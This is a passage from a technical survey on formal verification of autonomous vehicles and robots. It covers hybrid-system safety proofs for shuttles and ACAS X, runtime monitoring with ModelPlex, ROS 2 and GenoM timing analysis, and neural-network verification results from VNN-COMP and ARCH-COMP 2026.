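No controller can stop someone from running into a parked robot, so Mitsch and colleagues proved several versions of safety for moving obstacles. One version, "passive safety", requires that the robot is never moving when a collision happens. The robot must therefore allow for an obstacle approaching at the obstacle's top speed for as long as the robot takes to stop. For the shuttle in the example, a pedestrian walking straight towards it at 1.5 m/s raises the required distance from 13.2 m to 17.1 m.

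A passively safe shuttle could still stop right in front of a cyclist. "Passive friendly safety" prevents this by requiring a robot to leave others enough room to stop. For a cyclist who rides at 5 m/s, takes a second to react and brakes at 2.5 m/s², the shuttle must leave an extra 10 m. A third version makes a robot responsible only for the area its sensors cover, but requires it to be able to stop within that area.

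A robot that never moves satisfies all of these, so the team also proved that a safe robot can reach a waypoint and cross an intersection. The intersection proof assumes that crossing traffic stays above a minimum speed, because a stopped vehicle could otherwise block the robot forever.

Cautious assumptions about obstacles can slow a robot considerably indoors. With 0.25 m of clearance at a doorway, a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.05 s can drive at up to 0.61 m/s if everything around it stands still. If obstacles might move at 1 m/s, the limit falls to 0.12 m/s.

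People can still make mistakes when they use a proved formula. The paper's table of minimum distances for moving obstacles repeats the figures for stationary ones. For a robot and an obstacle both moving at 1 m/s, the table gives 0.61 m, but the proved formula gives 1.70 m.

### ACAS X: checking a system designed by others

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration. It gives pilots vertical advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", to keep other aircraft from coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same time. The system chooses each advisory by interpolating a large table of scores, which its designers optimised by computer instead of writing the advice as rules.

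Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues considered the table too large to verify directly, so they worked out a "safe region" for each advisory (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015). For a climb advisory, they traced the path of a pilot who complies as weakly as the rules permit, accelerating upwards at a quarter of gravity until reaching the advised rate. Any pilot who complies will be on or above this path, so another aircraft that stays far enough below or to the side of it is safe. The team proved this for a hybrid model of the two aircraft, then compared the regions with the table's advice.

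The most natural formula for a safe region refers to every future moment, which makes it easy to prove things about but slow to evaluate. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) first tried to prove safety from a version that uses only direct arithmetic, but this was much harder. They instead proved that the natural version is safe and that the two versions are equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this pair of formulas as a case study in proving that a change to a hybrid model is correct, since the slow version would be unsuitable for a real aircraft.

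The comparison covered all 648,591,384,375 grid points in the table. The 2015 analysis found that, if pilots respond after three seconds, the table's advice was outside the safe region at 2.3% of the points (about 15 billion) even though another advisory was inside it. The other 97.7% includes points where no advisory was provably safe, so it is not a safety rate.

Many of the 15 billion counterexamples were false alarms. ACAS X is designed not to disturb pilots unnecessarily, so it often gives mild advice first and strengthens it later, but in the model, pilots follow the first advisory forever. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed for a second advisory, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on their assumptions about the pilot.

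In one of the more alarming original counterexamples, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 ft/min towards another that is 600 ft higher and descending at 1,500 ft/min. If neither changes course, the first will pass well above the second. The table advises the first aircraft not to climb, so it levels off and the other descends into it 20 seconds later, unless ACAS X corrects the advice in time. The developers had also found this behaviour in simulations, but a similar counterexample in the 2015 analysis led them to improve how the system estimates timing.

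Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification. Between grid points, interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best at any surrounding point. The analysis also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and an intruder flying in a straight line.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped the straight-line assumption by modelling the encounter as a game. The intruder can manoeuvre at any time, perhaps unhelpfully, and the proof shows that the pilot has a winning strategy, meaning some way to avoid a collision whatever the intruder does. This still requires limits on how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, because nobody can reliably escape from a more agile aircraft. (A version for drones, ACAS Xu, inspired research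 on replacing the table with neural networks, which need different methods.)

### Recent work on road vehicles

Researchers have since applied KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera, to software for self-driving cars. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) covers the controller in Autoware, an open-source driving system. It proves that the vehicle in a hybrid model stays safe and that some control strategy takes it to its target, whether the vehicle starts below, within or above a given speed range. It combines these proofs with monitoring of the running controller. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the prover to a car with a neural-network controller.

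The Autoware work also shows that proofs need maintenance. Earlier researchers had proved properties of the same model, but their proofs used commands that recent releases of KeYmaera X no longer support. The Autoware team had to redo the proofs from scratch, although the mathematics had not changed.

### Where the machine departs from the model

The shuttle's proof holds for every positive value of b, so it covers both wet and dry roads, but it doesn't establish which value to use. If the tyres can manage only 2 m/s², the shuttle needs 22.2 m of room ahead before accelerating from 8 m/s, instead of 13.2 m. A controller that still assumes 4 m/s² will approve an unsafe acceleration at 15 m, even though its formula is correct.

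Engineers can deal with wind and slopes in much the same way, by assuming a limit on their effect. If a gust or a downhill road can push the vehicle forwards at up to 0.5 m/s², braking is at least 3.5 m/s² and acceleration at most 1.5 m/s², which raises the distance to 15.1 m. With B = v² − 2 × 3.5 × D, any braking stronger than 3.5 m/s² makes B fall, so the proof works for every pattern of wind within the limit but doesn't cover stronger gusts.

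Engineers can also misread ε, which Mitsch and colleagues define to include sensor and actuator delays as well as computing time. An engineer might enter only the software's cycle time and forget that the brakes take another 0.2 s to engage. At 8.5 m/s, the calculated stopping distance would then be about 1.7 m too short. Whether the software always finishes within ε is a separate question about task timing.

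Changing parameters is easier with a symbolic proof than with most other methods. If the shuttle gets new brakes, engineers can put the new value of b into the same theorem. The safe regions for ACAS X also carry over to new versions of the table, but engineers have to rerun the comparison, which took about eight days on a ten-machine cluster. Changing the model's structure, for example by letting the shuttle reverse, requires a new proof.

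None of these proofs covers the controller's code. The SAMS team, who verified the braking-zone program for factory vehicles, did prove properties of C code, but they reasoned about the vehicle's motion on paper. Mitsch and colleagues regard the two kinds of proof as complementary.

Rounding can introduce errors between the proof and the program, because proofs about motion use exact real numbers and computers do not. Suppose a map records positions in metres north of the equator. Toulouse is about 4.8 million metres north, and single-precision numbers of that size are half a metre apart, so the distance between two such positions could be wrong by up to half a metre. Using double-precision numbers or measuring from a nearby point would make the error negligible, but someone has to check that the programmers did so.

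### ModelPlex: detecting when the model is wrong

ModelPlex is a method for checking during operation whether the model still matches the vehicle. It tests whether the model allows the change from one sampled state of the vehicle to the next.

As *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains, the method takes a single cycle of the hybrid model and forms the statement "some run of this cycle starts at the old values and ends at the new ones". This statement contains open choices and differential equations, so it would be awkward to evaluate on a moving vehicle. The prover therefore reduces it beforehand to ordinary arithmetic, with a proof that the resulting check is correct. For the shuttle's controller, the main part of the check would be

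a⁺ = −b, or (a⁺ = A and v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) ≤ D)

where a⁺ is the acceleration that the controller has just chosen. The controller itself can be complicated and unverified, because the monitor rejects any choice that the proof does not cover. Mitsch and colleagues point out that this makes their results usable with other navigation algorithms too, including sampling-based path planners. In this respect, ModelPlex resembles Simplex, an older design that switches to a backup controller when the main one misbehaves. One difference, according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), is that Simplex monitors only the controller's decisions, whereas ModelPlex can also check the physical motion.

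Suppose the model assumes the shuttle brakes at 4 m/s² or more. A shuttle that brakes from 8 m/s should be moving at 6 m/s or less after half a second. If the road is slippery and the shuttle is still moving at 7 m/s, no run of the model matches the measurement, and the monitor triggers a fail-safe action such as an emergency stop.

In this case the alarm is correct but too late. If the shuttle started braking with 8 m left, it now has 4.25 m left and needs 12.25 m to stop, so it will hit the pedestrian at about 5.7 m/s. It is already braking as hard as the road permits and has no better action. The monitor would be more useful if it detected the poor grip at an ordinary stop earlier in the trip, when the shuttle could still slow down and use a lower b from then on.

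Monitors also depend on sensors, which never give exact values. The 2018 work extends ModelPlex to systems whose state is partly hidden, and Mitsch and colleagues proved that a robot stays safe if it adds its maximum position error to the required distance. If the shuttle's localisation error can reach half a metre, it therefore has to keep an extra half metre of clearance. This margin does not help if the perception software misses the pedestrian altogether.

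## Functional modules, middleware and timing

The proofs about motion assume that the controller can act at least once every ε seconds. This depends on the functional modules that link the sensors to the motors. Programmers usually write these modules in C++ or Python on top of middleware, software that carries messages between programs and often decides when their functions run. One of the most popular examples is ROS, the Robot Operating System, which first appeared in 2007. The original ROS left scheduling to ordinary operating systems and had no proper way to manage timing constraints, according to *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026). ROS 2 followed in 2017 with real-time use as a goal, and Autoware now runs on it.

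A functional module can run without a formal model, whereas a planner needs an action model to run. Developers don't have to specify how long each of a module's functions takes or which data it shares, and teams often reuse other people's modules without knowing either.

Several kinds of fault can occur here even if every algorithm is correct. Modules can deadlock, for example when the mapping module locks the map and waits for the position data while the localisation module has locked the position data and is waiting for the map. Modules can also miss deadlines or use stale data, such as a map showing where a pedestrian was a second ago. They can also use different units or frames of reference. If one module sends a speed of 29 in km/h and another reads it as m/s, the calculated braking distance is 13 times too long. An obstacle 12 m ahead of a lidar on the roof is only 10 m from a bumper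 that sits 2 m further forward.

### How long the shuttle can take to react

Ingrand's 2018 talk gives the task periods for a shuttle's software. A laser task produces a scan every 40 ms. Two collision checkers, apparently one for the road straight ahead and one for the planned path, run side by side every 40 ms and set speed limits. A fusion task combines the limits every 10 ms, the path follower produces a command every 20 ms, and a low-level task passes commands to the vehicle every 20 ms. (The names of the tasks' inputs and outputs suggest this order.)

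Assume that each task reads its input at the start of a cycle and delivers its output by the end. In the worst case, new data arrives just after a cycle has started. It then waits almost a full period for the next cycle and takes up to another period to come out. For the whole chain, the delay is at most

2 × (40 + 40 + 10 + 20 + 20) = 260 ms

At 8 m/s, the shuttle travels 2.1 m in the first 260 ms or so of its response. That leaves 240 ms of the allowed half-second for the brakes to engage.

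The true worst case could be shorter. If every task finished within a fifth of its period, the bound would be 130 + 26 = 156 ms. The worst case could also be longer. For example, it would grow by 40 ms if the software needed a second scan to tell a pedestrian from noise. The calculation is invalid if any task overruns its period.

Researchers call this delay the maximum reaction time. They also study data age, the age of the sensor data behind a command when the command takes effect. Casini and colleagues report a proof that the maximum data age equals the maximum reaction time once a system has finished starting up. This is convenient because a program can check data age just by timestamping each scan.

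### Why ROS 2 is hard to predict

A ROS 2 program consists of callbacks, functions that run when a timer goes off or a message arrives. By default, a component called the executor runs them in rounds. It collects the callbacks that are ready, runs each one to completion, and only then checks for new ones. Within a round, it runs timer callbacks first, then message callbacks in the order the programmer registered them.

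Suppose an executor has three callbacks: a control timer that takes 5 ms, a map update that takes 40 ms and an emergency stop that takes 1 ms, registered last. A stop message that arrives just after a round has begun waits 45 ms for that round to end. If the timer and the map update are ready again by then, both run first, and the stop callback starts 90 ms after the message arrived. The shuttle covers 0.72 m in that time. Registering the stop callback before the map update would cut the wait to 50 ms.

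The executor can also skip timer activations, because it runs each callback at most once per round. A control timer set to 20 ms runs only once every 45 ms if rounds take that long, and a proof that assumed ε = 20 ms would no longer apply. Messages wait in a queue instead of being skipped. If they arrive faster than rounds finish, the module works on older and older data until the queue fills up and messages are lost.

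Casini and others published the first description of this algorithm two years after ROS 2 was released, and the official documentation now uses their description. The algorithm also changes between releases. In early releases, timers did not have to wait for a new round. More recently, developers have been moving towards running callbacks in order of arrival. A software update can therefore make a robot's timing model wrong even if the robot's own code has not changed.

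### GenoM: code and model from one description

GenoM, the module language from LAAS, requires programmers to declare much of what ROS leaves implicit. They split each long-running service into short C or C++ functions called codels, and state which data each codel uses, which codels may follow it, and its worst-case execution time. A service that drives an outdoor robot called Mana to a given position looks roughly like this:

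```
GotoPosition         in the task "plan", every 500 ms
  start              reads position and map     up to  50 ms
  read_ports         reads position and map     up to  50 ms
  compute_speed      uses no shared ports       up to 200 ms
  write_port         writes speed               up to  50 ms
```

After write_port, the service pauses until the task's next period and resumes at read_ports. The programmers kept compute_speed, the slowest codel, away from the shared ports so that other modules would not have to wait for it.

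GenoM then fills in templates, which are files of fixed text mixed with small scripts. A script can, for example, loop over the services in a description and write a function for each. Some templates produce code that connects the codels to ROS or to PocoLibs, a middleware better suited to real-time work. Others produce formal models in Fiacre, UPPAAL or BIP.

*Model Checking Real-Time Properties on the Functional Layer of Autonomous Robots* (Foughali, Berthomieu and colleagues, 2016) describes the translation to Fiacre. Each codel becomes a state that the model can leave at any moment up to the codel's worst-case time. If several codels may come next, the model allows all of them. A codel that shares data gets two states, one for waiting and one for running, and can start only when no conflicting codel is running. The model checker TINA then explores every combination.

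Because GenoM generates the code and the model from one source, both are updated the next time it runs after someone changes a period or adds a codel. A model written by hand can become wrong with the first change to the code. The templates could still contain mistakes. Foughali and colleagues say they chose the translation rules carefully, and writing them exposed bugs in the existing implementation, which they fixed. *Runtime Verification of Timed Properties in Autonomous Robots* describes a translation from GenoM to BIP as sound, meaning that what holds in the model also holds for the original.

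### What the proofs found

Mana's navigation software has four modules with nine threads and more than 35 codels. Foughali and colleagues first checked each module alone, letting any request arrive at any time. For the most complex one, which drives the motors, TINA built 10.9 million state classes (groups of states that differ only in exact timing) in 18 minutes. All the periodic tasks met their deadlines.

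When the team combined the four modules, every task except the route planner could overrun its period, because codels in different modules had to wait for the same ports. No task could be blocked forever, though. Doubling the 50 ms period of the task that sends speeds to the motors was enough for it to meet its deadlines, but by the same reasoning as for the shuttle, this change can add up to 100 ms to the reaction time.

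The combined check took under 40 seconds, but it assumed that every task had its own processor core and covered only one navigation scenario, so its result can't be assumed to hold for everything the robot might be asked to do.

TINA also proved that Mana's motor module ends its speed-tracking service, and so sends a speed of zero, within 72 ms of a request to stop. It found a counterexample for 71 ms, so the bound is exact to the millisecond. In later work on the same four modules, *GenoM3 Templates* gives a bound of 560 ms for a stop request sent to the route planner. Most of the difference probably comes from the planner's 500 ms period. At the shuttle's speed, a vehicle would travel up to 0.6 m before braking begins if an emergency request went to the motor module, and up to 4.5 m if it went to the planner.

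The same work covers a drone with five modules, 13 tasks and more than 65 codels. Several of the tasks run a thousand times a second. Tasks also wait for locked data and for a free core, so adding up their execution times is not enough to show that they meet their deadlines. The Fiacre model includes the cores and the scheduler. In about seven minutes, TINA proved that every task meets its deadline while the drone hovers on a four-core computer. It also found that with two cores, the task that estimates the drone's position can miss its deadline, and the team showed that three cores are the minimum.

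In a talk a year later, Ingrand reported that the drone's tasks met their deadlines on an eight-core computer but not on a four-core ODROID-C0 board. Ingrand did not explain the difference, but a slower processor would be enough to cause it. A proof that four cores are enough holds only for the execution times in the model, so engineers have to measure those times on the computer that will fly.

Minnie, the car-park robot, is larger, with nine modules, 22 tasks and 170 codels. The generated models are about 9,000 lines long for UPPAAL, 9,500 for Fiacre and 27,000 for BIP. Exhaustive checking becomes difficult at this scale, and LAAS researchers have tried several ways to address this. In *A Two-Step Hybrid Approach for Verifying Real-Time Robotic Systems*, Foughali (2020) first applies a simpler mathematical test. If it succeeds, the critical tasks are guaranteed to meet their deadlines.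 Statistical model checking then provides evidence, though not proof, for other properties.

### Running the model on the robot

Another way around the limits is to run the formal model on the robot in place of the ordinary code. *Rigorous design of robot software* (2012) did this with BIP on an exploration rover, after an offline check that the model had no deadlocks. BIP's engine executed the model and enforced its rules as the rover moved.

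Dal Zilio, Hladik and colleagues (2022), in *A formal toolchain for offline and run-time verification of robotic systems*, do the same with Fiacre. They use an extended version of the language in which a model can call the C and C++ codels, and an engine called Hippo to run it. Every run of the robot then corresponds to a run of the model, so properties proved offline should carry over. LAAS reports that Hippo has controlled a drone from its onboard computer at 10,000 cycles a second, which suggests that speed is not a serious obstacle. (Ingrand's Proskill programs run on the same engine.)

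Running the model also makes it easy to add checks. In one test on Minnie, BIP's engine had a rule to stop the robot if the lidar data was more than two seconds old. When Ingrand deliberately delayed the data, the rule triggered as soon as the two seconds were up, and the stop command followed 7 ms later. The mechanism works, but two seconds is a long time to wait when the robot can travel 16 m in that time. The log also contains warnings that the GPS, lidar and motor modules had broken timing constraints in the model. It does not show why, though the engine's own overhead may be the cause. Such violations would undermine an offline proof that relied on those constraints.

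### What remains unmodelled inside the codels

Minnie's codels contain about 14,000 lines of code, and the modules and their libraries total about 200,000. The formal models include almost nothing about what this code computes. They represent each codel as a time limit, a list of the data it uses and a list of possible next steps, so every proof about Mana would still succeed if compute_speed returned a speed with the wrong sign.

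The time limits are not proved either. *GenoM3 Templates* explains that the team gets them by running the modules and timing each codel. On a crowded street, a collision checker might have to process more points than it did in any test, and its codel could then exceed the measured worst case. Static analysis can calculate a true upper limit for some programs, but it is difficult for complicated code on modern processors, and the limits tend to be far above typical times.

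Of the faults listed earlier, GenoM's models are well suited to finding deadlocks, missed deadlines and stale data, but they generally miss mismatched units and frames. One of the drone's services takes a target position as three plain numbers, whose type doesn't show whether they are in metres or feet, or whether the position is relative to the drone or the room. Programmers could catch many of these mistakes by using types that include units, which takes much less effort than model checking.

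### Adding models to ROS 2

Most roboticists are unlikely to rewrite their modules in GenoM, so other researchers have tried to analyse ROS 2 as it is. Response-time analysis calculates an upper bound on delay without exploring states. An engineer supplies each callback's worst-case execution time, a limit on how often events can trigger it, and the minimum processor time the operating system guarantees. The analysis finds the longest possible delay for each callback and adds these delays along the chain, much as in the shuttle example, but it also accounts for the executor's rounds.

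This scales better than model checking, but it depends on researchers having understood the executor correctly. Casini and colleagues describe two published analyses of the multithreaded version. Both missed cases in which a low-priority callback is repeatedly passed over and may never run. Harun Teper and others found the problem and proposed a change to the executor that they proved would prevent it.

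Intuition is not very reliable here either. Teper's group reported cutting delays by up to 40% with changes that included running message callbacks before timers, but in an experiment on Autoware, giving message callbacks priority made delays longer. The effect evidently depends on how a particular system combines timers and message callbacks. Another project optimised the configuration of a self-driving racing car's software, which lowered the calculated bound on delay by up to 50.2% but the longest measured delay by only 19.8%.

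Other researchers model-check ROS 2 programs. Researchers have modelled ROS with timed automata since at least 2017, and by 2025 Lukas Dust and others had produced reusable UPPAAL templates for callbacks, message channels and two historical versions of the executor. Their method checks delays and queue overflows. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) uses a modelling language whose components exchange messages, much as ROS 2 programs do. *AS2FM* (2025) applies statistical model checking to ROS 2.

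These models usually come from a person's description of the robot, so they lack GenoM's main advantage. If someone changes the code without updating the model, the proof stops applying without warning. Tracing tools can help by extracting the callbacks and their measured times from a running system, but they can only record behaviour that occurs during the trace.

### RoboChart, RoboSim and verified kernels

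Engineers use RoboChart, developed at the University of York, to design a robot's behaviour as state machines with timing. A tool translates these into CSP, a formal language for processes that communicate, and a model checker can then look for deadlocks and other faults before anyone has written the code. RoboSim is a companion language for simulations, which work in cycles of reading sensors, computing and setting outputs. Engineers can check that a RoboSim model does only what the RoboChart design permits.

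This approach can express what the robot as a whole should do, which GenoM's descriptions of individual modules cannot. Getting people to use it is difficult. Ingrand groups RoboChart with languages such as Esterel and warns, "beware of acceptability". He describes his own bottom-up approach as more modest than top-down ones, but it starts from a framework that the roboticists at LAAS were already using.

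The operating system's kernel sits below the middleware and divides memory and processor time between programs. seL4 is a small kernel whose developers proved in Isabelle that its C code meets its specification. It has run on an unmanned helicopter, where security testers who controlled one part of the software could not break into the flight controls. On the shuttle, a kernel like this would prevent a faulty mapping module from overwriting the braking module's memory. It would not ensure that the braking module is correct or that its commands arrive in time. ROS 2 most often runs on Linux, which is far too large for a comparable proof.

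### How much deployed code has a model

No one seems to have counted how many deployed modules have a formal model, but the share is probably tiny. The GenoM models mainly cover robots at LAAS and its partners. For ROS 2, Casini and colleagues think the most important remaining task is to get research results into the official version, starting with agreement on what a better executor should look like. *Towards a Verifiable Toolchain for Robotics* describes the European project CONVINCE, which aims to help developers build fully verified software, but it targets the deliberation layer above these modules.

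In practice, developers mostly measure delays. One study timed a path of 12 programs and 15 callbacks in Autoware, from the lidar to the controller's output. Such measurements help developers find bottlenecks, but the longest delay in a test may be well below the longest possible delay.

Most of the published analyses cover only the main processor, but perception software often runs neural networks on a graphics processor. ROS 2 has no built-in way to schedule work there. In a 2025 study of a drone, programs that used the graphics processor without coordination slowed each other down and missed deadlines.

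## Neural networks: exact models without specifications

The neural networks that run on those graphics processors have exact formal models but usually no specifications. A trained network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and repeats this layer by layer. The file that developers load onto the vehicle is therefore already the formal model that Ingrand expected to be hard to extract. People train a network on examples because they cannot write down the function they want, so they have nothing exact to compare the trained network with.

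This is much less of a problem for networks with a few inputs of known meaning. A cruise controller might take five numbers: the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. An engineer can write a rule over these, such as "if the gap is under 10 m and closing at more than 5 m/s, brake". A network that takes a colour image of just 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and none of them means much on its own, so nobody can write the equivalent rule about a pedestrian.

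There is still fairly little research on verifying learned components in robots. Azaiez and colleagues found that 31 of the 181 papers they reviewed applied formal methods to at least one such component, and at most six of those 31 appeared in 2024. A separate community does most of the work on verifying neural networks, and it treats the network as a mathematical object and often ignores the robot around it.

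### How a verifier bounds a network

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with 0. A verification question consists of a range for each input and a condition on the outputs. The verifier must prove that all inputs within these ranges produce outputs that meet the condition, or find an input that doesn't.

One exact method turns each unit y = ReLU(z) into constraints and gives them to a general-purpose solver:

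y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  and either y = 0 or y = z

Handling the "either/or" takes the most computation. Each unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Modern verifiers therefore start with quick-to-compute bounds on each unit's output. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), using a separate unit for each term, and x ranges from −1 to 1. The output is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives each unit a range of 0 to 1, but it doesn't track the relationship between the units, so it gives their difference a range of −1 to 1.

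Better methods remember that both units depend on the same x. They enclose each unit between two straight lines. On this range, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2 and never below αx, for any α from 0 to 1. Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives

output ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx

With α = 0, the right-hand side can reach 1, which is no improvement. With α = ½, it equals ½ for every x, so the output is at most ½ and, by symmetry, at least −½. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α across the whole network.

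If the specification requires the output to stay below 0.1, a bound of ½ is too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. When x is positive, both units equal x, and when x is negative, both are 0. The output is exactly 0 in each case, which completes the proof. This method is called branch and bound. In a large network, the verifier keeps splitting on undecided units and drops each branch as soon as its bounds satisfy the specification. In principle it always reaches an answer for a ReLU network, but every split can double the work.

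### ACAS Xu, where real specifications existed

Mainly to save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the large table of scores in ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X. Each network has 300 units and five inputs, which describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, strong right turn, and do nothing.

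Because every input has a physical meaning, the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex could state ten properties that an aviation engineer would recognise. One of them requires that if an intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the drone, "do nothing" must not have the best score. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, for a total of 186 checks.

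These questions have since become a standard test at VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. Many of α,β-CROWN's proofs took about two seconds. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement, but branching clearly matters too, since SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that uses linear bounds without branching, settled only 92.

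The ten properties are real requirements, but they are far from a complete specification. Each covers one region of the input space, and a network could satisfy all ten while giving terrible advice outside those regions. They also concern only single advisories, so they don't establish that a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart, which also depends on how the aircraft move between advisories.

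### What verifiers could settle in 2026

The 2026 competition was larger than the previous one, with eleven teams instead of the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted. The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. That average hides large differences, and almost a third of the questions come from one benchmark of small text classifiers. Here are its results on some of the others:

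| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules for advisories | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | Safety of a controlled system | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ViT (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |
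| VGG-16 images | 138 million | Local robustness | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but in some of its questions only a single pixel can vary, so most of its units are effectively fixed. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller and much harder to verify, partly because they multiply computed values together instead of only adding and clipping them. Some benchmarks leave out questions that a basic method could answer, so these figures are not success rates for typical images.

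ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's result is hard to believe because it settled only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 questions. The transformer benchmark excludes most images with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" would probably not be caught.

Verifiers have bugs too. The organisers marked 94 of NeuralSAT's answers as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN had one such answer. Rounding can also cause errors. On a new cruise-control benchmark with 50 questions, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and two other tools reported violations of 17, so at least one question has both a proof and a counterexample. No tool was penalised, probably because the rules accept counterexamples that violate the output condition only if a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed.

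As with planning, the remedy is to have the fast tool produce a certificate that a simpler, trusted program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition. Such certificates matter more as AI writes the verifiers. Two researchers had Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second, settling 3,108 questions with no incorrect answers.

### What local robustness leaves out

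Of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, 23 come with a description. Eleven of these test only whether small changes to an example change a network's answer, and they contain 2,227 questions, about two-thirds of the total. Four are mainly tests of the verifiers themselves. Two check that a network agrees with another model, and the remaining six include requirements that somebody might set for a real task, such as a limit on the error of a database index. Of those six, only ACAS Xu, cersyve and a drone-stability benchmark concern how a vehicle or machine should move, and together they contain 278 questions, or 8% of the total.

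A network is locally robust at an image x if it gives the same answer for every image x′ whose pixel values all differ from those of x by at most ε. The transformer benchmark uses ε = 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Robustness is popular because it can be stated for any classifier without defining what the classifier should recognise. It is a weak requirement for the same reason, since even a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image satisfies it.

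Researchers can exclude such networks by also requiring the correct answer at x, which takes a human label. The proof then covers a small box around each labelled image, but a camera on a moving shuttle will almost never produce an image inside one of those boxes. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel sideways in front of a white wall, the pixels at the edge of the coat change by far more than 1/255. Rain, dusk and a different coat change the image even more.

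Some benchmarks replace arbitrary pixel changes with physical ones. MetaRoom tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved that it does in 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or a 4,000th of a degree, and any robot's vibration would exceed them.

The counterexamples are arguably more useful than the proofs. One of the traffic-sign networks classifies 96% of German test images correctly, yet across that benchmark's 45 questions, α,β-CROWN found 36 robustness violations and no tool proved any case robust. A developer should worry if a network's classification changes when the pixels barely change, but a network that is robust to such changes could still fail to recognise a stop sign with snow on it.

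Training for robustness makes proofs easier but lowers accuracy. Six networks in another benchmark were trained with the best current methods for this. On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, the more accurate network for ε = 2/255 is right about 85% of the time, and α,β-CROWN proved it both right and robust on 60% of the test images. For ε = 8/255, the corresponding figures are 58% and 35%.

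### Networks in a control loop

The natural specification for a learned controller describes the vehicle's behaviour rather than the network's output. In the usual set-up, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the network is the feedback controller for a machine that has its own model, either differential equations or a hybrid automaton. Requirements such as "keep a safe distance" then come from the physics, as they do for ordinary control.

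Closed-loop reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states. The tool bounds the network's commands over that set, uses the equations of motion to compute which states the vehicle could be in one control period later, and repeats this with the new, usually larger, set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for the time analyzed.

Loose bounds are worse in a loop because each step's bound is computed from the previous one. Suppose the shuttle's speed is off by up to 1 m/s and the network removes half the error at each step. After ten steps, the true error is at most 0.001 m/s. A naive tool doesn't track how the correction depends on the error, so it allows an error of +1 to occur with a correction of +0.5. Its bound therefore grows by half at each step and reaches 58 m/s after ten. Serious tools avoid this by expressing the command as formulas in terms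 of the state and carrying these formulas from step to step.

ARCH-COMP, another annual competition, has a category for such systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 benchmarks, some with several variants, making 23 problems in total. At least one of the four tools fully settled 21 of them, 14 by proof and 7 by finding a violation. The controllers are small, with at most 1,000 units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

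In the cruise-control benchmark, a car travelling at about 30 m/s follows another at about 32 m/s, with a gap of at least 79 m. The car in front starts to brake at 2 m/s². The network must keep the gap above 10 m plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 m at the start. All four tools proved that it does so for five seconds, each using at most four seconds of computing. The scenario is rather gentle, since the car in front is still travelling at about 23 m/s after five seconds, and in the earlier RSS example it braked four times as hard.

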